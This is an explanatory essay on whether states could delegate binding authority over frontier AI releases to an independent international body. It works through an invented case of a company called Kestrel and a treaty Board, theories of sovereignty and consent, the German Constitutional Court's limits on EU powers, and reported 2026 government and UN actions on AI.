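# Delegating Binding Oversight of AI to Independent International Bodies

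## What binding oversight of AI would mean

Under binding international oversight of AI, states would give an independent international body the legal power to overrule companies' decisions about frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The body could forbid a company to train, release or keep running such a system, and the company would have to obey. The states could take this power back. As of late 2026, no body holds such power worldwide, but courts and inspectorates in other fields hold parts of it. Most of the evidence on whether the idea could work comes from analogies with them.

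In this invented case, thirty states have signed a treaty that creates a Frontier AI Board with nine members. Kestrel, a company with its head office in one of those states, finishes training a new model in March and plans to release it on 1 June. Kestrel is both the developer (the company that trains the model) and the deployer (the company that puts it into use), as is common with frontier models. Its testers have found that a determined user can use prompts to get around the model's safeguards and get help attacking hospital networks. They believe they have fixed most of the problem. The Board's testers disagree, and in May the Board forbids the release until Kestrel can show a fix.

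Kestrel objects that the flaw is narrow and that a rival in a non-member state will release something just as capable by August. Kestrel's government agrees. It can enforce an order it believes is mistaken, break the treaty, or leave it. The treaty allows any member to leave on twelve months' notice, and the cabinet begins to discuss that clause.

The Board in this story has binding authority, the power to issue decisions that the addressee must legally follow even if it disagrees. Its order is also an override, because it replaces Kestrel's decision about its own model. If the government leaves the treaty, that is revocation, and the treaty's duties still apply during the twelve-month notice period. This treaty gives the Board much more power than states usually give international bodies.

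### Five degrees of authority

Suppose first that the treaty allows the Board only to give advice. The Board publishes a report calling the release unwise, and Kestrel goes ahead on 1 June anyway. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar advisory role, assessing existing research and setting out options. Advice can still embarrass its target. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) gives the example of the UN committee against torture, which in 2006 called on the United States to close the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. The comment drew wide attention but was not binding.

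With the power to set standards, the Board could write the test that a safe model ought to pass, but Kestrel could ignore the test unless a law or contract adopted it. A standard can be adopted this way years after it is written. The Codex Alimentarius Commission issues food standards that are not binding by themselves, but a World Trade Organization agreement made them presumptive rules without giving the Commission any new power. A state that wants stricter rules must produce scientific evidence of a risk, and the EU lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef on that point.

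Inspection would let the Board's staff test the model themselves and report what they found. Chemical weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency have similar powers over states. Some monitoring bodies can only collect and pass on information, while others can declare a state in breach. Either way, Kestrel still controls the June release until somebody with other powers acts on the inspectors' finding.

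The Board might instead have the power to issue a ruling to a state. It would then tell Kestrel's government that the treaty requires it to stop the release, and the government would have to do so through its own law. Judgments of the International Court of Justice are binding in this sense. A ruling can be binding without being enforceable, so Bradley and Kelley measure legal effect on two scales, obligation and enforceability. The Court cannot enforce its judgments itself. A winning state can ask the UN Security Council to enforce one, but a veto can block the request, and the Council had never enforced a judgment when Bradley and Kelley wrote.

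An override addressed to a company is the strongest form, because it binds Kestrel directly. A ruling addressed to a state fails if the government does nothing. But if national courts treat an override as law, Kestrel would be breaking the law by going ahead with the release, and its government would have to intervene to protect it. States have let international bodies bypass governments in this way before. Decisions of the European Court of Justice take effect inside national legal systems, and the International Criminal Court can imprison individuals. Neither court was built to rule on a commercial product a few weeks before its launch, so they show that the legal form is possible but not much about how well it would work for AI.

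### Delegation and pooling

Delegation means handing a decision to someone else, who then makes it alone. For example, two neighbours who cannot agree where their gardens meet may hire a surveyor and promise to accept the line she draws. Pooling means that members decide among themselves, and a majority can bind a member who disagrees. The owners of flats in one building, for instance, may vote to replace the roof, and an owner who voted against it still has to pay.

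The difference between pooling and delegation matters to states because each government in a pooled body votes its own interest, whereas a body of independent experts or judges has no national delegates. The invented Board is a case of delegation. If the thirty member governments instead voted on Kestrel's release as a council, that would be pooling. Bradley and Kelley count both as delegation because, they argue, states grant authority to the collective just as they grant it to a court. Some scholars of the EU keep the terms apart, since a group of governments does not raise the same worry that an agent will drift from the wishes of those who appointed it.

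Bradley and Kelley define delegation as two or more states authorising a body to decide or act. A treaty in which states only promise to behave in certain ways contains commitments but no delegation. The grant of authority need not be binding, so a mandate to write reports qualifies. They sort such grants into eight types.

| Type of authority | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Make or amend treaties, or issue binding directives | UN Security Council resolutions on peace and security |
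| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute, with or without binding force | International Court of Justice |
| Regulatory | Write rules that interpret existing duties or fill gaps in them | World Trade Organization members, who can interpret trade agreements by a three-fourths vote |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Check whether states keep their commitments, and sometimes penalise them | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
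| Agenda-setting | Put proposals before lawmakers or keep them off the agenda | European Commission, which alone may propose EU laws |
| Research and advice | Gather information and recommend | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | World Bank |
| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | World Health Organization, which hires outside groups for work within countries |

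One body often holds several of these types of authority at once. The invented Board monitors when it tests Kestrel's model, regulates if it also sets the pass mark, and does something close to adjudication or enforcement when it forbids the release. Bradley and Kelley warn that an argument that is sound for one type of authority may fail for another. Their warning applies to every comparison between AI and other fields. For example, a good record for weapons inspectors, who monitor, is weak evidence that a body that issues orders would work well.

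The types also help explain why two studies seem to disagree about how common delegation is. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, examined a large set of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of them delegate something, most often dispute settlement. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argued that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and that states limit them carefully. Both claims can be true because Koremenos counts delegation of any kind, including an agreement to send disputes to an existing tribunal, while Guzman and Landsidle look for decisions that national governments no longer control. A power to forbid the release of a frontier model would be a delegation of this rarer kind.

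### What makes a body independent

An independent international body is one that several states create and whose members make decisions without instructions from any government or company. A treaty can easily require this independence, but in practice it depends a good deal on who appoints the members, how long they serve and who provides the funding.

If Kestrel's government could choose a member of the Board for each case, as states typically do in one-off arbitration, it would have a sympathetic member on the Board. A member who serves a short term and hopes for another has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. A long, fixed term removes some of that pressure. Withholding money is a more direct form of pressure. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. Iran and the United States set funds aside in advance for the tribunal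 that settles claims between them, so that neither could cut off its funding. Companies could also threaten the independence of an AI body by offering money, computing power or future jobs to the people who judge their models.

Bradley and Kelley add that a vague mandate gives a body more freedom than a precise one, because its members have more to interpret. A body is also more independent when states find it hard to leave, since they can't easily threaten to do so. By that measure, making an AI overseer easier to revoke would also make it less independent, though people want both qualities.

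### Why it matters that states can take the authority back

Supporters of binding oversight can defend the grant of authority because it is revocable. A government that can leave has not given up its right to govern, and it may sign a treaty that it would otherwise refuse. It can also withdraw from a Board that turns out to be incompetent or captured. But supporters need withdrawal to be slow, because a government that can leave as soon as it receives an unwelcome order has committed itself to very little. Bradley and Kelley explain that states delegate partly to make their promises believable, since promises are harder to break when another body monitors and perhaps enforces them.

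Opponents also care about the withdrawal clause. Those who fear a loss of self-government want to know whether a government could actually leave. A formal right to withdraw can be nearly unusable when membership is tied to other arrangements, as the euro is tied to the EU's monetary policy. Other opponents doubt that the body would achieve anything, and they can cite the right to withdraw as the reason, because the government most at odds with an order is the one most likely to leave over it.

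In Kestrel's case, the answer depends heavily on the length of the notice period. If the period is one year and the government gives notice in May, the order binds it until the following May, by which time Kestrel's model may be out of date. With a one-week period, Kestrel could release the model on 1 June almost as planned.

### Who can stop a release in late 2026

Developers make the first, and usually the only, decision about whether to release a model. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have questioned within their companies whether it would be safe to release their most advanced internal models.

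Some governments can issue binding orders to AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals anywhere in the world unless it obtained a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg account in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first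 known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Fable 5 had already gone on general release that week, so the government had in effect halted a running system. US vetting of models before release was only voluntary, as Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* notes.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine the company if it refuses. The Commission is a partial exception to the rule that no international body has this power, because states created it and its members may not take instructions from governments. But its authority covers only the EU market, so Kestrel could still release its model everywhere else.

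Nothing comparable existed at the global level by late November 2026, although several governments had moved towards the idea. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. According to Biometric Update, the signatories envisaged an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. These powers include standard-setting and some form of inspection, but not the power to give orders. Singapore's proposal for a UN convention, made days later, leaves open whether an international body would have enforcement powers of its own.

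In November, companies that joined the French-led Paris call promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The text is non-binding, so each company still decides whether to shut down its systems. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work out a common framework for AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the summit's closing declaration was a political appeal, not an agreement.

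The UN has two standing AI bodies, both created in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel looks fairly independent in how its members are appointed and in their freedom from instruction, but less so in its funding, which depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

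The Panel is independent but has almost no authority. The UN General Assembly asked it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, along with shorter thematic briefs, and excluded military AI from its remit. Its second brief, in November 2026, advised that countries can adapt openly available models to local needs instead of building their own frontier models (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026), but governments don't have to follow this advice. Even a proposal to enlarge the Panel's role falls well short of letting it override decisions. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes that the Panel periodically review the threshold above which a future treaty on extreme AI risks would apply.

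The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and other interested groups for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its report there, and the two co-chairs end the meeting with a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Kestrel could still release on 1 June even if the Panel described the flaw and the Dialogue discussed it.

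## Two views of sovereignty and what each allows

The two UN bodies could not stop Kestrel's release because governments have kept that power for themselves. Whether a government could remain sovereign after giving that power to an outside Board depends on what sovereignty is. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway, 2008) divides it into four properties: a state has authority to govern, no authority ranks above it, it is independent of outsiders, and its authority covers a particular territory. The Board's order mainly affects independence, because nine people who take no instructions from Kestrel's government would decide what a company in its territory may release.

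Few scholars now share Hobbes and Rousseau's view that sovereign authority must be absolute, under which no state could accept the Board's orders and remain sovereign. Two other views are more common. According to the first, a state stays sovereign as long as nothing binds it without its consent. According to the second, states can pool their sovereign authority, and a state may control more by doing so than by keeping all of its own. Both views allow a body like the Board, but they lead to different designs.

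### Consent as the source of obligation

Voluntarism, the view that international law binds a state only to what it has consented to, owes much to two court cases about ships. In March 1921 the English steamship *Wimbledon* reached the Kiel Canal in Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia were at war and Germany was neutral, so the canal's traffic director turned the ship away. But the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed in 1919, required it to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to the League of Nations' new court in The Hague.

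In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued that a neutral state's right to turn away war supplies was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not give up in advance. The judges rejected this argument. They accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but did not regard this as a loss of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Similarly, an adult who signs a lease has less freedom to move house, but someone whom the law forbids to sign leases at all has even less freedom.

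The judges also said that a court should read a restriction on sovereignty narrowly if its wording is in doubt, though not so narrowly as to contradict plain terms. If states drafted an AI treaty that only allowed the Board to "supervise safety", Kestrel's government could argue that it never agreed to let the Board forbid a release.

The other case began in August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule forbade it.

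The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come "from their own free will", expressed in treaties or in customs they accept as law, so no one may presume that a state's independence is restricted. The judges added the firm limit that a state may not exercise power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it.

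Together the two judgments explain how a sovereign state could accept the Board. The state is free to grant the Board powers by treaty, and the Board has only those powers. Its inspectors could enter Kestrel's data centre only if the treaty gave them that right. Kestrel's rival in a non-member state would owe the Board nothing. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it.

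Voluntarism also makes withdrawal seem natural, because if consent creates a duty, withdrawing consent should end that duty. Hathaway relies on this idea when she defends delegation. She considers the power to revoke consent even more important than the original consent.

But a right to leave does not follow from consent alone. A person who makes a promise voluntarily cannot cancel it by changing her mind. The *Wimbledon* judges saw no conflict between sovereignty and the rules for the Suez and Panama canals, which some states had accepted as permanent restrictions. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally may not leave a treaty on its own if the treaty has no exit clause. The UN Charter has no such clause, and most lawyers think members cannot revoke it. Kestrel's government can leave its treaty because thirty states agreed to a clause that allows exit with twelve months' notice. Without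 that clause, sovereignty alone would probably not have allowed it to leave.

### What makes consent binding

In chapter 10 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a deeper problem. He argued that consent creates duties only if some rule already makes it binding, and that this rule cannot itself depend on consent. Suppose Kestrel's government signs the treaty and later denies that its signature created any duty. The other members reply that states must keep their agreements. The government can then ask why it must follow that rule. If they answer that it once agreed to the rule, it can ask why that agreement was binding, and so on without end.

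In a master's thesis, *The Authority of International Law*, Van de Poppe (2018) calls the same difficulty the "voluntarist dilemma". A law has no real authority over a state that can escape it whenever it wants to, but if the state can't escape, something other than its own will must be binding it.

Hart looked for that something in practice. He rejected the theory that law is a set of commands from a sovereign, and Morss argues in *Sources of Doubt, Sources of Duty* that this was in many ways an attack on state sovereignty too. Hart thought that officials within a country share a basic test for what counts as law, which he called the rule of recognition. He doubted that international law had such a test, although he still counted it as law. Green reports in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law* that some later scholars believe it does have one, in the shared behaviour and attitudes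 of state representatives and perhaps of international courts. Judge Weiss, who dissented in the *Lotus* case, went further and wrote that nations have "no other sovereign than international law". On all of these accounts, one government cannot abolish the duty to keep agreements by ceasing to believe in it.

Hart also pointed to states that did not exist when the rules were made. Iraq became independent in 1932 and Israel in 1948, and nobody doubted that general international law applied to them from the start. A landlocked state that acquires a coast likewise has to follow the existing rules of the sea. A voluntarist can answer that such states consent silently by joining the community of nations. Hart found this answer unconvincing, and he seems right, since these states had no chance to refuse.

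New states have more choice over treaties than over general rules. When a state breaks up, its successors can usually decide which of its treaties to keep. Serbia, for example, chose to take on Yugoslavia's obligations. But there are exceptions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long held that a successor state inherits treaties on the conduct of war unless it declares otherwise. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that people keep the protection of the main treaty on civil and political rights when their state dissolves.

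Under the rule of continuity, a change of government, however radical, does not release a state from its treaties. Hathaway counted 261 completely new constitutions since 1960 among the 187 states that had a constitution when she wrote. A government that came to power after Kestrel's state joined the treaty would inherit the Board's orders, even if it had campaigned against them.

Hart's argument does not count against delegation, because the Board's treaty would rest on the same rule as every other treaty. But it weakens the idea that each government remains the final judge of whether it is bound, since a state that wants to leave has to follow withdrawal rules it didn't write alone.

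### Pooled sovereignty and control over outcomes

The second view begins with what states want to achieve. In *Ironies of Sovereignty* (2002), the American political scientist Robert Keohane describes the EU as a case of pooled sovereignty. Its members have transferred legal authority over some matters to the group, which can act without giving each member a veto. Keohane treats sovereignty less as a territorial barrier than as something governments can bargain with. A government offers to limit its own freedom in exchange for limits on others.

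Some scholars, including Andrew Moravcsik in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), distinguish pooling sovereignty from delegating it. The difference affects how much influence a government keeps. If sovereignty were pooled, the thirty member states would vote on the order, and Kestrel's government could look for allies and might win. The invented treaty delegates the decision, so the government has no vote and can influence the order only through the treaty's wording, the choice of Board members and the threat to leave.

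Supporters of pooling claim that a state can gain control over outcomes by giving up control over decisions. Suppose each of the thirty member states has one company able to build a model like Kestrel's, and a serious flaw in any of these models could help attackers shut down hospitals in all thirty states. A government acting alone can stop only its own company's release. Under the treaty, it loses the final say over that company, but all thirty companies must follow a rule it helped write. If it cares mostly about keeping its hospitals running, it has more control than before.

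No country can protect the ozone above its own territory by cutting only its own emissions. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of members can change how much of a listed substance states must cut, and the change binds those who voted against it. A state that loses such a vote has to give up a chemical it wanted to keep, but in exchange it gets cuts from other countries that it could not have ordered itself.

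How much a state gains from the bargain depends on which other states join and whether they obey. If Kestrel is right about its rival in a non-member state, Kestrel's government has given up its say over Kestrel without getting any control over the rival. A state also gains less if it usually disagrees with the other member states. The Board takes no votes among governments, so a state's gain there depends on how closely the judgement of the Board's nine members matches what its government would have wanted from other countries' companies.

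### Where consent falls short

Hathaway thinks delegation is often a way of using sovereign authority. She was answering a group of American critics whom the legal scholar Peter Spiro had named the "New Sovereigntists". They feared that international law was moving power from national lawmakers to distant institutions. She argues that they overlooked consent, but she takes their worry seriously and looks at several cases in which a state's consent means less than it seems to.

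One difficulty is that the people who approve a treaty may not be the people who make ordinary laws. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty once two-thirds of the Senate approves, and the House of Representatives has no part in it. A president could therefore use a treaty to get a rule that Congress as a whole would have refused. There is some evidence that governments do this. Research that Hathaway cites found that the more people in a country who can block legislation, the more likely its government is to seek an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that forces policy changes. She proposes that countries approve treaties the same way they pass laws, as most already do. For an AI treaty, this would mean a vote in every chamber that could otherwise have regulated Kestrel.

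An international body may also act in ways that the states that created it did not expect. The European Court of Justice ruled that European law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, though the founding treaty contained neither rule. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell, whom Hathaway quotes, believe the judges did this despite governments' declared opposition. Moravcsik explains European integration as a series of rational choices by national leaders. Hathaway argues that governments often want a body to develop because they cannot foresee every case when they sign. She still regards unexpected powers as perhaps the main source of conflict between delegation and sovereignty. The issue would matter for the Board because nobody can list in advance what future models will be able to do.

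Unequal power can make consent less free. In the 1850s an American naval squadron pressed Japan into signing a treaty that opened its ports. Today a treaty is void if a state signed it under an unlawful threat of force. By that standard the *Wimbledon* case is an awkward foundation for voluntarism, because Germany had accepted the Versailles treaty after a military defeat, while the Allies were threatening to resume the war.

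Pressure today is usually economic. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico would have preferred no agreement, but joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because Canada and the United States had already made a deal and staying outside would have left Mexico worse off. An AI treaty could put small states in the same position if its members shared advanced chips or models only with one another.

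Hathaway recommends exit clauses and renegotiation for most of these problems. They help less against unequal power, because a state too weak to stay out is probably also too weak to leave.

### Powers that a people may not hand over

Some critics think the amount of consent doesn't matter. Jeremy Rabkin, an American scholar of law and politics, argues in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government needs sovereign states. Officials hold their powers under a constitution and answer to the country's voters and courts for how they use them. If a government lets foreigners make its decisions, it gives away something that belongs to the people, and the new decision-makers answer to nobody in the country. John Locke made a similar argument in 1689. Because a legislature's power comes from the people, he wrote, it may not transfer that power to anyone else.

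Rabkin accepts treaties in which governments exchange promises, because each government carries out its own promise and answers for it at home. Kestrel's government could therefore promise the other twenty-nine states that it will block dangerous models, and it could listen to foreign experts about which models are dangerous. But it could not agree to obey nine outsiders whatever they decide. The US government's rejection of global AI governance reflects a similar concern.

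American courts have shown some sympathy for this position. Zaring, in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*, notes that the federal appeals court in Washington saw "serious constitutional questions in light of the nondelegation doctrine" when agencies carry out certain treaties. That doctrine limits how far Congress may give its lawmaking power to others. Zaring also quotes the legal scholar Julian Ku, who points out that the federal government has much weaker control over international organisations than over agencies or states. Congress can question the head of an American agency and rewrite the law that governs it, but it could do neither with the Board unless other countries agreed.

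Rabkin's argument is strongest against a body with broad powers that a country cannot realistically leave. It is less convincing if the national legislature can still take the decision back. In the United States, for instance, Congress can pass a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, and American courts will then follow the newer law. The country would still breach its international duty, and other states might retaliate, but its own legislature would have the final say over domestic law. As Hathaway observes, a constitution also binds people who never voted for it. Most democracies accept that because they can amend the constitution.

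### The limits set by Germany's Constitutional Court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has taken a position between Hathaway's and Rabkin's. It allows parliament to transfer specific powers to the EU, but not the power to decide how far the EU's own powers reach, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Whoever holds this power can later take any other, so a country that gave it away would be giving up power without limit, even if the transfer appeared limited.

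The Court set out this position in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU. It let Germany ratify the treaty on the understanding that the EU would have only the powers its members had given it. If an EU institution exceeded those powers, its act would have no force in Germany, and the Court would check for itself whether an institution had exceeded them. The Court also stressed that the member states remained the masters of the treaties.

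In 2009 the Court approved the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU, but it first required a law that gave the German parliament more say over future extensions of EU power. It also named areas in which a democracy must keep enough room to make its own choices, including criminal law, the use of force, basic decisions on taxes and spending, and cultural matters such as education and family law. A power over military AI would probably fall within these areas, but a narrow power over the release of frontier models doesn't obviously belong in any of them.

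Germany's Constitutional Court first used its power to reject an EU act in May 2020. The case concerned the PSPP, a European Central Bank programme for buying government bonds, which the European Court of Justice had approved. The German judges found that the bank had not shown how it weighed the programme's benefits against its economic side effects, and they called the European judgment incomprehensible on this point. They declared both institutions had exceeded their powers. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank provided a proper justification.

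The German judges did not stop the purchases, but they did get the European Central Bank to explain its reasoning, in documents that the German parliament accepted. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them later that year, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

The PSPP case is encouraging for an AI treaty in one respect, because a national court enforced a limit without breaking up the organisation. But thirty countries might have thirty such courts. Kestrel could ask its national court to rule that the Board had exceeded its powers, and companies elsewhere could do the same. If the courts disagreed, the same order might be valid in some member states and void in others. Most constitutional courts would also need longer to decide than Kestrel has before 1 June.

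Narrow powers also make an international body easier to accept. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) links the wide acceptance of many international organisations to their specific tasks, which make them look more like offices than governments. That acceptance comes under strain when their decisions affect other areas of policy.

### Why consent does not make a body legitimate

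Even if Kestrel's government consented freely and kept its right to leave, it might still ask why it should respect a decision it believes is wrong. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule. People have a reason to follow such an institution's rules even when they disagree with a particular rule, much as club members follow rules they agreed to when they joined. An institution can have the right to rule even if few people believe it does, and it can lack that right even if many people believe it has it.

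They argue that the consent of states alone cannot create this right. A government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on when it signs a treaty. If every state had to consent, tyrannies could veto useful institutions. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining. Voters also have little influence over officials in their own country's bureaucracy, and even less over officials in an international one.

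Buchanan and Keohane also point out that a democratic government answers to its own citizens and not to foreigners who suffer from its decisions. This is a problem for Rabkin's view because if Kestrel's model helps someone attack a hospital abroad, the patients have no vote in Kestrel's country. Rabkin could reply that the patients have no vote on the Board either. The Board would at least be responsible for considering them, but only if its mandate covers harm outside the member states.

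Consent still matters in their account, because they presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. They add three tests. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not get otherwise, and no feasible alternative can be much better. Its actions must match its own procedures and stated goals.

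The UN's Oil-for-Food programme did badly on this last test. It let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s to pay for food while sanctions were in force. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Critics charged that the UN offices responsible for it had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution passes these tests, because the institution controls the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want it to publish the information outsiders need, justify its more controversial decisions in public, and let critics challenge the standards used to judge it. If an institution keeps refusing to provide information, they count that against it, even without proof that it did something wrong.

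They hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the three tests it passes, and that a flawed institution can still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough. This allowance could be dangerous in AI oversight, because supporters of a poor Board could excuse almost any failing by pointing to the catastrophe it might prevent. The comparison is only useful if somebody estimates what would probably happen without the Board, including what national regulators would do.

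### The order against Kestrel under each view

For a voluntarist, the order is valid if Kestrel's state ratified the treaty and the text clearly gives the Board power to forbid a release. The drafters would therefore have to name that power, define the models it covers and state where inspectors may go. They would also have to include an exit clause, since the general law of treaties might not let a state withdraw without one. The government could use that clause to leave, but it would have no ground for ignoring the order until the notice period ended.

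Someone who sees sovereignty as pooled would ask what Kestrel's government gets in return for obeying. It gets little if most of the leading developers are outside the treaty, so this view requires the states where they are based to join before the Board starts issuing orders. The Board would also have to apply the same test to every company. Otherwise a government could lose control over its own developer without getting protection from anyone else's. Leaving the treaty should be a slow process, because each state gives up its freedom relying on the others to do the same.

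Rabkin's position rules out this order, even if parliament approved the treaty and can leave it. It would allow the Board to send its findings to Kestrel's government and a minister to decide under national law whether to stop the release. Voters could then punish the minister for a bad decision. But the minister could also side with Kestrel, so the Board would again only be able to advise.

The German judges' approach would allow the order if the power behind it has clear limits. Suppose the treaty lets the Board block models that give serious help with cyberattacks. The finding about hospital networks would fall within that power. If the Board blocked the same model because it might put people out of work, it would be extending its own powers, and a court that followed the German example could refuse to enforce the order. The Board also could not lower its own threshold. Governments would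 have to propose the change and parliaments approve it. This would be slow in a field where new models appear every few months, and a Board that stayed within an old threshold might miss a new danger.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard would require the Board to explain publicly why Kestrel's fix was not good enough and to give Kestrel and independent experts a chance to reply. The Board would also have to show over time that its orders prevent harm that national regulators would not have prevented. Publishing everything would be unwise because attackers could use the prompts that get around the safeguards. The Board could publish its reasons and the type of failure, and let a small group of outside testers see the rest. The public would have to trust those testers, so the treaty would need to specify who chooses them.

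## Why states accept or refuse an authority above them

Under most views of sovereignty, Kestrel's government can accept the Board's orders, but it also needs a reason to, because joining means giving up decisions it could have kept. One common explanation is that governments give up this control to make their own promises believable, so that they can get believable promises from other governments in return.

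### How an outside judge makes a promise believable

Suppose the thirty governments had signed a simpler treaty with no Board, in which each promised to stop its companies from releasing dangerous models but decided for itself which models were dangerous. Governments could easily make this promise, but Kestrel's country would find it harder to keep as Kestrel's launch approached, because it would lose jobs and tax revenue under a ban. Kestrel's argument that the flaw is narrow is at least plausible, so ministers could accept it without feeling that they had broken their word.

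The other twenty-nine governments can predict this, since they would be tempted to do the same for their own companies. Each then has less reason to restrain its companies, so the treaty may change very little, even if all thirty governments would prefer that everyone kept to it.

The Board's nine members don't collect Kestrel's taxes or need its employees' votes, so other governments no longer have to guess how generously Kestrel's government will interpret its own promise. That government can still break the promise, but only by defying a public ruling. Even governments that intend to keep their promises therefore have a reason to want the Board.

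*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a commitment credible if other states believe that the state making it will keep it. Game theorists add that keeping the promise must still be the rational choice when the time comes. A government can help to ensure this by "tying hands", which means accepting a penalty that applies only if it later breaks its word. A public vow to obey the Board would tie a government's hands, because defying an order would then damage its reputation. A government that means to keep the vow therefore has less to lose by making it than one that doesn't.

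Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a harder promise than one about product releases, but two of the problems they describe would also affect the Board. First, power can shift. A penalty that deters a state today may mean little to it once AI has made it much richer or stronger, so an ambitious state could promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage, and then break the promise. Second, intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once they can get it. Kestrel's government might obey the Board for years while Kestrel is one of several similar companies, then defy it when Kestrel pulls far ahead, which is also when the other states would most need it to obey.

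Concern for its reputation might not be enough to keep a state from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with an overwhelming lead may not need those dealings.

But a promise can be useful without being certain. Patell and Guest point out that rivals don't know whether AI can give one country a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, or whether it would abuse it. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to stop them from doing something drastic. Similarly, the Board would need to make each government confident enough in the others to restrain its own companies, but it would not need to guarantee every government's good behaviour.

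### Agents and trustees

How much an outside judge strengthens a promise depends on who controls the judge. A builder is the agent of the homeowner, who can tell him to move a wall and dismiss him if he refuses. A parent who saves for a child's education may instead appoint a trustee. If the parent later wants to spend the money on a car, the trustee should refuse, because the trustee's job includes protecting the money from the parent.

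The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this distinction to the EU in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). Governments that want to save time or obtain expertise can use an agent and correct its mistakes. To make a long-term promise believable, they need something closer to a trustee, because a delegate that follows their changing wishes gives others no more reason to trust the promise. If Kestrel's government could replace the Board's members in May, the other governments would learn very little from the Board's approval of Kestrel's model.

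Karen Alter, a scholar of international courts, argues in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008) that international judges are usually trustees. Governments choose them for their personal or professional reputation, and they use their own judgement to decide on behalf of somebody else. Alter doubts that threats over reappointment or budgets explain much of what such judges do. A government that dislikes a ruling often has to argue about what the law means and try to persuade the judges and others who follow their rulings.

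Governments could use agents for some of the work under an AI treaty. A laboratory that runs agreed tests on Kestrel's model can be an agent, because governments can repeat the tests and hire a different laboratory if its work is poor. A trustee is better suited to deciding whether to stop the release, because that requires judging how much risk is too much, and a trustee can resist pressure from Kestrel and its government for a favourable answer better than an agent can.

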